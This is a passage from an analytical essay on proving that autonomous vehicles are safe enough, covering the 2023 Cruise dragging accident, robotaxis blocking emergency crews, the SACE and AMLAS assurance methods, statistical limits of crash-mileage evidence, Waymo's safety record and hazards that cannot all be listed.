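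A limit on a vehicle's operating conditions is hard to enforce if its designers don't know the limit exists. If few people in the training images wear yellow, a learned detector may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person, and its output may not reveal the failure. The vehicle is then outside the conditions it can handle, even on a clear, dry day.

A vehicle also has to fit into a social system that its designers do not control. A human driver who sees a large fire a few blocks ahead may take another street to avoid the fire engines. A robotaxi that continues toward the fire may obey every traffic rule and still get in their way.

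The remaining duty is to obey the law and act ethically even when breaking a rule might reduce the total risk. One manufacturer had to recall a driving system that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that rolling stops prevent rear-end collisions, and argue that people would still regard the system as unreasonably risky. A company using a SFAIRP calculation could wrongly accept such a system if it treated an illegal manoeuvre as just another safety measure.

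Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make all these errors too, but argue that engineers could previously assign the duties to the driver and now have to build them into the machine. They want to redefine safety as a set of constraints, partly because companies have an incentive to read the present definitions in whatever way makes compliance cheapest. The gap is wider in the engineering standards than in British law, because Section 3 of the 1974 Act covers risks to the public from a company's work whether or not anything malfunctioned.

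### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Its operator, Cruise, hired a law firm and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to investigate. Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024) includes both reports, with parts of Exponent's technical report blacked out.

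The taxi and a Nissan with a human driver had been waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both started across the intersection, and a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event | Taxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
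| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi hits her, then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

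Most of the taxi's actions made sense given the information its software was using. It accelerated towards the crosswalk because the software predicted, correctly, that the woman would be out of its lane by the time it arrived. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it compared each path only with the taxi's own, so it did not account for what would happen if the two collided.

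The software would have made an emergency stop if it had classified the collision as frontal. But just before the impact, the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact and responded by trying to pull over into the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but an error in its map meant that the software did not accept the position. Pulling over clears the road after a minor collision with another car, but it was very dangerous with a person under the taxi.

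The taxi stopped when it did because the woman's body had held back its wheels. A software check on the car's mechanical condition detected that one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others and triggered a stop. The check limited her injury by luck. The taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to Koopman (2024) in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the accident hardly fits ISO 26262's idea of a malfunction. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. The first conclusion is open to dispute. Exponent said that the taxi might still have hit her if it had reacted when the Nissan did so, 2.9 seconds before the taxi's impact. That is hard to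 reconcile with its calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have been enough to avoid her. Koopman adds that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the taxi more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane.

It is foreseeable that somebody may be under a car after a collision, however they got there. Cruise staff called some of the expectations about tracking the woman "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Nobody would have predicted this exact chain of events, but a SFAIRP argument does not depend on predicting it.

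The remedy was also cheap. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed a month after the accident, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 recalled driving systems drove 40,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 38 million miles and have between 0.4 and 4 such collisions annually. Cruise had already written a software update that would have kept the taxi stationary. Unless staying put created a serious danger of its own, it would have been very hard to argue that the update's cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

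### When stopping is the hazard

Koopman notes that SAE J3016 requires a "minimal risk condition" only to be a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk need not be minimal, and a stop that protects the passengers may block an ambulance and increase the danger to the person waiting for it.

San Francisco's firefighters had been reporting such problems for months before the accident. In January 2023, a crew was putting out a fire on a pavement when a Cruise car approached quickly and stopped between them and their engine, according to an incident report by the San Francisco Fire Department (2023). Mission Local (2023) described another case, in which a driverless Jaguar failed to recognise a fire hose and kept going after a police officer lit a road flare. Officers eventually got it into "park" in the middle of an intersection. Most drivers would understand a flare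 even without a rule about it in the highway code.

The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) separates incidents in which cars stopped harmfully from those in which they drove harmfully. Some cars stopped on the way to an emergency or at the entrance to a fire station. Others drove into the firefighters' working area or came close to hitting people or equipment. The distinction matters because making cars stop sooner, the obvious remedy for harmful driving, can cause more harmful stops.

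According to Mission Local (2023), the department had written about 55 reports by August 2023, most of them since May. The total later reached 74. That August, the state's utilities regulator allowed Cruise to expand its paid service across the city. San Francisco asked for a stay, arguing that the regulator had approved the expansion despite acknowledging the interference.

These reports show that the hazard is real, but not how large the risk is. Crews wrote down only what they saw, the companies did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly, and nobody definitively showed that a delay had harmed anyone. A company would therefore struggle to calculate how many deaths a remedy would prevent, but some remedies cost so little that it hardly needs to. For example, Koopman and Widen suggest that robotaxis leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights on is nearby,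 and avoid roads where another robotaxi is stuck.

Autonomous vehicles have continued to obstruct emergency crews since Cruise's taxi service ended. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) describes crews still complaining of blocked routes and a city supervisor who wanted fines. Leong's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (2026) reports that the national road safety regulator was pressing developers to solve the problem that same month. Trevellyan's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026) reports that by September San Diego's city council was also asking for more safeguards.

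A fleet can have a good crash record despite all this. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo's data show its taxis are much less likely than human drivers to cause serious injuries. A regulator that looked only at the overall balance of crashes could approve the fleet without considering the fire engines.

### Deriving hazards from decisions

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York has developed a method called SACE for building safety cases that take account of these problems. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, set out eight stages, and developers return to earlier ones when later work reveals something new:

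1. Define what the system does autonomously, and where.
2. Identify the hazardous scenarios.
3. Specify how the system must behave to be safe in them.
4. Turn this into safety requirements for each level of the design.
5. Justify the design.
6. Find and manage the failures that the design could introduce.
7. Show that the system stays safe outside its defined operating context.
8. Verify the system.

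At stage 2, engineers break each operating scenario into steps and find the points where the system has to choose. For each choice, they list the possible states of the world, what the system might take the state to be, and its options, then work out what each combination would lead to. In one example, a robot in an office building detects an object in its path and can carry on, slow down, go round the object, or stop and wait. Hawkins and colleagues mark "stop and wait" as a possible obstruction hazard even when the robot has detected the object correctly. An analysis that starts from malfunctions would probably miss this hazard, because the robot hasn't malfunctioned.

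The same method works for the Cruise taxi's choice after a collision:

| Where the person is | Where the software places the person | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the car | Under the car | Stay still | No dragging, but a blocked lane |
| Under the car | Beside the car | Pull over | The car drags the person |
| Beside the car | Beside the car | Pull over | A clear lane, if nobody is in the way |
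| Beside the car | Under the car | Stay still | A lane blocked unnecessarily |

The table covers the accident even though it doesn't mention a Nissan. It also shows the trade-off, since wrongly staying still blocks a lane, while wrongly pulling over may kill someone. If the software is unsure where the person is, the car should stay still. But engineers would find the dangerous combination only if they had considered that a person might be under the car.

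### Arguing about operation outside the domain

Most safety cases cover only the operating domain. SACE splits the main claim in two: the developer must argue that the system is safe inside the domain and that it remains safe outside. The second claim, covered in stage 7, needs evidence that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely, and has a suitable strategy for operating outside the domain.

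Recognising the boundary is difficult because a system can measure only some of the conditions that define it. A car may have no instrument to measure rainfall, but it may have automatic wipers. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using the point at which the wipers switch to rapid, provided this happens before the rain reaches the limit in the car's specification. A drone designed for winds of up to 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit to allow for sensor error. The developer also has to prevent the system from switching rapidly back and forth when conditions are close to the limit. These margins make the system stop working earlier than strictly necessary, and the company can take the lost operating time into account when it decides how wide to make them.

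Once a system has crossed the boundary, SACE requires a "minimum risk strategy", which can be a set of behaviours and need not end in a stop. An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep should rise. The hospital shuttle cannot clear the fog, so it might drive slowly to the next lay-by and stop in the road only if it can no longer detect the kerb. Its strategy should also rule out stopping at the ambulance entrance.

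SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, so a company that uses it in Britain or Australia still has to show separately that the risks are ALARP. It also leaves legal and ethical questions to separate guidance and focuses on one system at a time. A strategy that is safe for one car may be dangerous when many cars adopt it on the same street. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of Waymo cars stuck in traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and needed towing, but no one was hurt.

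### What remote assistance restores

Robotaxi companies employ people in control centres who can see through a car's cameras and help when it has trouble. This restores some human judgement and gives people at the scene someone to talk to. About eight minutes after the Cruise accident, emergency crews used the taxi's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep it still while they freed the woman.

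Remote staff cannot respond as quickly as someone already driving. The taxi moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, and was already pulling over when its remote staff in Arizona connected, within five seconds. Even a person in the car may need a long time to take control. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after a handover, time in which a car at 19 mph travels about 300 metres. They add that people are poor at monitoring a machine that seldom needs them, and lose the skills they would need in an emergency. Someone who misunderstands what the system is doing may also override a safe action.

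Remote staff depend on what the car sends them. The first clip from the Cruise taxi lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. The staff also had a live connection and apparently realised that the woman was badly hurt, but a bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that the staff did. Having a human in the loop was of little use without a rule about whom to call. Cruise's own incident team first classed the accident as minor, partly because of how the remote staff had described it.

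The connection can fail too, and it tends to fail for many cars at once. Koopman and Widen mention a group of robotaxis that stopped when a concert elsewhere in the city overloaded the mobile network. Even with a working network, there may not be enough staff. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs two minutes of help every eight hours. On average about four operators would be busy, so a team of ten should normally be enough. But if a power cut disables the traffic lights and every car needs help at once, the last one will wait more than three hours.

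Remote assistance can therefore support claims only about decisions that can wait, and the company has to show that the car is safe while it waits. Koopman recommends a brief pause after any detected collision so that a remote operator can look before the car moves. The pause has almost no drawback beyond blocking a lane for a little longer, and it would probably have prevented the dragging in October 2023.

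Koopman also thinks that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that a safety driver would have prevented the dragging. Under SFAIRP, keeping an attendant is always a possible measure, so the company needs to justify removing one. Suppose attendants for a fleet of 100 taxis cost £10 million a year. With the value of preventing a death at £2.4 million and a disproportion factor of 10, the company could remove them only if they would prevent fewer than about 0.42 deaths a year, leaving injuries aside. A mature fleet would easily meet this test, but the operator of a new one may not know how many deaths attendants would prevent. The best evidence is a record of every time an attendant stepped in during the trials, with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

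## How much can testing and operation show?

A company that wants to remove its attendants has to estimate how many deaths they would prevent, but deaths are too rare to measure this in a trial. Other parts of a SFAIRP argument need different evidence, which has its own weaknesses.

| What the company must show | Usual evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It searched for hazards | Hazard studies, incident reports, trials | A careful search can still miss a hazard |
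| It considered the options | Dated lists of measures, with reasons for each decision | The team may leave out options it did not want |
| Its measures work | Component tests, track tests, simulation | Test conditions may differ from service |
| What a rejected measure would cost | Quotations, engineering estimates, lost operating time | The company supplies the figures and gains if they are high |
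| How much risk remains | Crash rates, miles without an accident | Deaths are rare and the system keeps changing |

Testing and operation are most useful for showing that safety measures work and how much risk remains. They also sometimes reveal a hazard that nobody had listed. A reviewer has to check the rest of the safety argument mostly by reading documents.

### Miles without a death

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without killing anyone. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the probability of this record is exp(−*rn*). A rate that makes this probability less than 5% is hard to reconcile with the record, so the 95% upper bound on *r* is the value at which exp(−*rn*) = 0.05. This gives *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

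Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, which the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive.

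Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, reproduces a mailing-list exchange in which Derek Jones calls the 400-year figure "just silly". Jones points out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, a professor at City St George's, University of London, replies that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before mass deployment. A large fleet collects miles quickly, but it does so by exposing the public to a vehicle whose safety nobody has yet established.

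The same arithmetic requires even longer records for the mine deciding whether to buy a sensor for its haul trucks. The mine assumed 0.02 deaths a year without the sensor and 0.008 with it. It would have to run its trucks for 150 years without a death to support the first figure from its record alone, and for 375 years to support the second. Both figures therefore have to come from models and tests of the equipment.

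Developers often estimate the number of deaths from counts of more common events, such as hard braking and minor collisions. This works only if they know the ratio of those events to deaths. The ratio for human drivers may not apply to an autonomous vehicle that never speeds but might keep driving with a person trapped underneath.

### Adding evidence from before the first mile

Aviation engineers met this problem much earlier. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that testing cannot establish the failure rates expected of life-critical flight software, which can be as low as one per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low would take 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 340,000 years on one test rig. Running several separately written versions of the program does not avoid the problem, because showing that the versions fail independently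 would also take an impractical amount of testing.

Bev Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking how much confidence an observer should gain from watching a system run. Someone who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and then sees 1,000 hours without a failure, should give the system only even odds of running another 1,000 hours without one. Strigini says the limited flying before an airliner is certified adds almost nothing to people's prior confidence that accidents would be as rare as one per billion hours.

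But the rule of three ignores the precautions that every developer of a driverless car takes. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Strigini and colleagues later applied to such cars, takes them into account. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires the developer to assign a probability to every possible death rate, which no engineer can honestly do. The conservative method needs only a simpler statement, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least ten times as safe as human drivers. It then considers every probability distribution consistent with that statement and uses the one least favourable to the developer.

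Let *p* be the human death rate, *ε* the lower rate the developer designed for, and *θ* the developer's prior confidence that the car achieves *ε* or better. In the least favourable case, the good cars are only just as good as *ε* and the bad ones are only just worse than *p*, because a car that is barely too dangerous is the kind most likely to survive testing. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the car's rate is no higher than *p* is at least

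*θ* exp(−*εn*) / [*θ* exp(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*) exp(−*pn*)]

With *p* at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and *ε* at a tenth of that, the mileage depends heavily on *θ*.

| Prior confidence that the car is at least ten times as safe | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

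A developer with good prior evidence needs almost 200 million fewer miles. One who is only 50% confident needs more miles than the rule of three requires, because the method makes worst-case assumptions about everything the developer has not claimed.

The 90% is hard to justify because it has to come from the design, the hazard analysis and the component tests. It is therefore only as good as the safety argument the miles are supposed to check. If the team has overlooked a hazard, its prior confidence is too high, and a clean record in places where that hazard seldom arises will not correct it. The method also assumes that future driving will resemble past driving. After a death it needs another assumption, a minimum rate that no real car could get below. Otherwise the worst case would be one in which all the good cars are perfect, and a perfect car could not have caused the death. Chambers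 quotes Strigini's own assessment that strong claims "remain hard to prove" even with this reasoning.

### Waymo's record

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The evidence covers the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. Waymo compares its crashes with those an average human driver would have over the same distance on streets in those areas, excluding freeways. It weights the comparison towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and counts every crash regardless of fault.

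| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply, about 3, 80 and 183. They account for chance in those counts but not for error in the human benchmark. Human drivers fail to report many crashes, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark, assuming that police never learn of 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo does not make this correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

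Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, checked the comparison by another method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the crash reports that companies file with the federal regulator and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. They counted 64 crashes involving Waymo cars that met this test over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024. The rate was 68% lower than for human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%), and the rate of crashes that caused injury was 81% lower.

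Results varied around the average. Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco but 3% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Only three of the crashes involved cyclists, so the true rate of cyclist crashes could have been anywhere from about 60% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo now has more than five times the mileage and reports 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists than human drivers.

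The main criticisms concern the comparison group. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that it includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, and write that a lower crash rate "does not mean" a deployment is safe. Of the 64 cars, 31 were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman objects to comparing new robotaxis with a human fleet that includes 20-year-old cars.

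Waymo has partial answers. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off fell by about as much as injuries did. Waymo also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars drove 25 million miles with 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent-model cars driven by people. Nobody has a good count of how far sober, attentive people drive, so it is still unclear how Waymo's cars compare with them. On the evidence so far, there is no reasonable doubt that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than average drivers do on the same streets.

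Researchers at Hunter College reported in July 2026 that Waymo's taxis caused more fatal crashes and injuries per mile than New York's for-hire drivers, but they later retracted the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*.

Waymo's results also cannot substitute for another company's. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no national rule requires operators to publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, so it can include every company that files crash reports, but it cannot show how often their vehicles crash.

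### What the data can say about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Waymo's total is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Even if none of the crashes had been fatal, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the national human rate Kalra and Paddock used.

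That national rate includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo's comparison does not apply. On other roads in the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's mileage would have about six fatal crashes on average. Zero or one for Waymo's cars would be good evidence of an improvement, but three would be weak evidence, because a fleet no safer than average would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo's count of crashes with a serious injury or a death is only about three, so the evidence is somewhere between weak and good.

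This rough calculation ignores differences between neighbourhoods, but it suggests that the data are closer to an answer than the national comparison implies. The earlier 50 million miles were too few to answer the question, because human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash on average over that distance, with about a one-in-three chance of having none.

### A good record and a missing measure

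All these figures measure the level of risk, and a low crash rate is no evidence that the company has taken every reasonable measure.

Waymo's data include roughly 183 injury crashes, of which 88 were rear-end collisions, only 48% fewer than the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were usually the ones hit. Suppose a brighter rear light would prevent one in ten of these collisions, or about nine injury crashes over the period. If it cost a few pounds per car, a company under the SFAIRP duty would have to fit it, and could not justify leaving it out by pointing to an 82% reduction in injuries.

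Waymo says the comparison cannot establish what level of safety is reasonable. It leaves that question to its safety case, whose criterion is the absence of unreasonable risk.

Crash data can suggest a measure like the rear light much more easily than they can prove it works. To reliably detect a 10% fall in its injury crashes, Waymo would have to drive about 2.2 billion miles with the light and another 2.2 billion without it. The Δ*N* in the ALARP calculation is therefore harder to measure on the road than the total risk, even for the largest fleet. Waymo would do better to test how much sooner following drivers brake when they see the light.

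Reviewing crashes one by one is also more useful for this purpose than comparing rates. Koopman proposes asking whether the vehicle did everything reasonable to avoid each crash, whoever was to blame. If another driver ran a red light and the robotaxi detected the other car in time to stop but did not, the developer has something to fix. The review should include incidents that injury rates leave out because nobody was hurt, such as passing a stopped school bus. Reviewers should also consider whether a sensor the vehicle lacked might have made an otherwise unavoidable crash avoidable.

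### Evidence for a learned component

Before a vehicle reaches the road, much of the evidence concerns its parts. For a part that learned its behaviour from data, the University of York has developed a method called AMLAS, which Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate with a detector for road signs. It is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and it has six stages:

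1. *Scoping*: establish what the detector does in the car and which hazards it could contribute to.
2. *Requirements*: translate the car's safety requirements into requirements for the model, such as how far away it must recognise a stop sign.
3. *Data*: specify and justify the images for training, validation and testing.
4. *Learning*: justify how the team created the model from those images.
5. *Verification*: test the model on images it did not see in training.
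6. *Deployment*: show that it still meets the requirements when it runs inside the car.

The team writes part of the safety case at each stage and returns to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem. For example, if the model misses signs in low sun during verification, the team may have to change the requirements and collect more images.

Scoping comes first because the same kind of error can be harmless in one place and fatal in another, and a single accuracy score would not show the difference. The detector might miss a stop sign and let the car enter a junction at speed. It might also read a sign correctly but misjudge its location. If the sign applies only to traffic leaving a motorway, the car could then stop abruptly on the main carriageway.

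The rule of three applies to images as well as miles. If the detector finds every sign in 30,000 independent test images, its miss rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. But images from the same video are not independent. If the 30,000 images show only 300 different signs, the bound is closer to 1 in 100.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) separates this statistical uncertainty from doubts about whether the evidence is complete and relevant. More images can narrow the statistical interval, but they do not help if they all show dry roads and the car will drive in snow. The paper found no industry consensus on which methods are sufficient to evaluate a learned component in a safety-critical role. It recommends combining measurements with reasoned argument and continuing to revise both after deployment.

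AMLAS starts from a safety requirement and shows that the model meets it. For a SFAIRP argument, the developer must also explain why it did not improve the model further, since it could nearly always have collected more data. A record of how the miss rate fell as the training set grew would be useful evidence. If the last doubling of the data hardly reduced the miss rate, the developer has a reason to think that another doubling would cost too much for the benefit.

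### Simulation

Developers use simulation because it is cheap and can stage events too dangerous to try on a road. Simulation is especially good at exposing weak systems. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system demonstrated 6 of the 14 driving competencies assessed and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The tests also uncovered previously unknown unsafe situations.

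A good result in simulation is harder to interpret than a bad one. A developer can simulate a billion miles in a short time, but the rule of three bounds the death rate only in the simulation. If the simulator leaves out the conditions behind a fifth of real collisions, no number of simulated miles without a death will provide evidence about that fifth.

Test results also depend on the choice of scenarios. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the crashes had all happened with humans driving, so the set could not include accidents that only a machine would cause, such as when a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

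The simulator also has to reproduce what the sensors detect. Just before the impact, the Cruise taxi's lasers could detect little more than the woman's raised leg. A simulator that gave the software a correct list of nearby people would not have reproduced the error that mattered. To make simulated evidence credible, a developer should take scenarios that its engineers did not rely on when they built the simulator, run them both in simulation and on a track, and compare the results. Agreement on dry roads would still not validate the simulation of heavy rain.

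### After a software update

Every calculation based on past miles depends on the system staying the same, but driving software changes often. Chambers, a systems engineer, argues that any change to the software, even to one number inside a neural network, invalidates the evidence from earlier safe hours. As an example, Chambers cites an internet outage in July 2019, when one faulty firewall rule at the company Cloudflare took down many websites. Koopman makes the milder claim that each update, equipment change or new operating area can make old data less predictive.

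Waymo combines most of its driverless miles across software versions because dividing them would leave too little data for each version. It uses separate tests to approve each release. Combining the miles is a sensible way to measure the whole programme's record so far, but it provides less evidence about the version now on the road.

Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks. Each version covers 24 million miles, and if nobody dies, the upper bound on the death rate is 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate. Injuries are more informative. At Waymo's present rate, the fleet would have about 16 injury crashes over those 24 million miles. The company would probably notice if an update doubled that number, but could easily mistake an increase to 20 for chance.

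Chambers's rule is too strict, though, because correcting a street name does not invalidate a company's evidence about its brakes. Confidence in the new version depends on confidence in the old one and on how sure the company is that the update made nothing worse. If the company was 95% confident in the old version and is 90% confident that the new one is at least as safe, it can be at least 85% confident in the new version. After two more updates of the same kind, with no new evidence, that minimum falls to 65%.

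A developer can support the claim that an update is no worse by replaying recorded journeys through both versions and examining every difference, repeating the tests that earlier versions failed, and releasing the update to a few cars first. This is easier when the change affects a small, separate piece of code. Retraining a neural network can alter its response to images unrelated to the fault the engineers wanted to correct, so they need to repeat much more of the testing.

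### Why Britain refused a numerical target

Some participants in Britain's consultations on driverless vehicles wanted the safety standard to include a number. They suggested requiring a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance as good as that of the safest few per cent of drivers. The Department for Transport declined to set one in its draft principles of June 2026, mainly because a numerical target would require large amounts of data and the department expects early British fleets to be small and confined to limited areas.

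Britain's roads have roughly five deaths per billion vehicle miles, about half the American rate. By the rule of three, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A pilot fleet of 100 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would need 150 years to cover that distance.

The Department for Transport also doubted that it could choose a fair benchmark. Risk varies between types of road, local data are often limited, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. In its draft, the department asks that any comparison with human drivers use unimpaired, undistracted people who obey traffic rules and drive in similar places. Waymo's benchmark of all drivers in American cities would not meet this standard. Collision statistics become available only after vehicles have been on the road, so the transport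 secretary cannot use them to decide whether to authorise a new vehicle.

This last reason seems decisive for authorisation but less convincing for vehicles already in service, at least for injuries. If the American benchmark applied, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over the pilot fleet's 4 million miles a year. A fleet with a record like Waymo's would have about three, and the difference would be clear within a year. A fleet only 20% better than human drivers would have 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A numerical target could therefore identify a very good or very bad fleet early, but not one close to Britain's "careful and competent" standard. The Automated Vehicles Act still requires the transport secretary to report every year on how the vehicles perform, and somebody will have to decide what number of injuries is acceptable.

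## What happens when the hazards cannot all be listed?

A fleet's injury record includes harm from every cause, even those its engineers never thought of. The rest of a SFAIRP argument is based on the hazard log. Nobody can list every hazard for a machine on public roads, and any measure that controls an unlisted hazard does so by luck.

People who call such hazards "unbounded" may mean any of three things:

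- *There are too many to list.* Twenty conditions that are each present or absent, such as rain, low sun and a parked van, have more than a million combinations.
- *The world keeps producing new ones.* Even a complete list would go out of date as people buy new kinds of scooter, cities redesign junctions and the developer updates its own software.
- *The harm has no upper limit.* A haul truck can kill only the people near it, but a general-purpose AI system might have no such ceiling. That problem is separate from the length of the list.

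Combinations can be dangerous even when every part is familiar. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a driverless car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding a portable sign, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent set of training images contains people, poles and stop signs, but perhaps not in this arrangement.

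### The unlisted remainder

The total risk of a system, in expected deaths per year, is

*R* = *f*₁*s*₁ + *f*₂*s*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*s*ₙ + *U*

Here *f*₁ is how many accidents the first listed hazard causes per year, *s*₁ is the average number of deaths in such an accident, and so on through the *n* hazards in the log. *U* is the expected number of deaths from everything else. Most safety arguments leave *U* out, in effect setting it to zero, and they then fail in four ways.

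The company cannot show that its hazard log is complete. An auditor can check every entry in the log but not the hazards missing from it, and a record of the company's search is evidence only that it searched diligently. If a second team finds nothing new, that offers some reassurance, but engineers with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

The company also cannot work out how much a measure would reduce the risk from a hazard it has not listed. The mine considering an extra sensor for its haul trucks could refuse it at a disproportion factor of 3, because the sensor would prevent only 0.12 deaths from listed hazards over ten years. If the sensor would also prevent 0.1 deaths from unlisted hazards over the same period, perhaps by detecting people in postures that nobody tried in the trials, the total would be 0.22.

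| | Listed hazards only | With the unlisted benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented in ten years (Δ*N*) | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Benefit, at £2.4 million per death | £288,000 | £528,000 |
| Cost ÷ benefit | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Most the mine must spend if *F* is 3 | £864,000 | £1.58 million |
| Result for a £1.2 million sensor | May refuse | Must fit the sensor |

An unlisted benefit half that size would be just enough to change the result. But the mine cannot measure it, and if it assumes 0.01 for this sensor, the supplier of any other device can ask for the same allowance. A measure can also add to *U*. For example, a more sensitive detector might make the trucks brake hard in a situation nobody has considered.

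The company also cannot tell from the argument when to stop searching. Looking for hazards is itself a safety measure, so in principle the company should continue until another round of searching would cost grossly more than it is worth. With the same values of *F* and *V*, the mine must hold a £20,000 workshop if it would lead to changes that prevent about 0.003 deaths. Nobody can estimate that without some idea of what the workshop would find. In practice, teams stop when the money runs out or when their meetings produce no new entries, but a team can run out of ideas before it has found every hazard.

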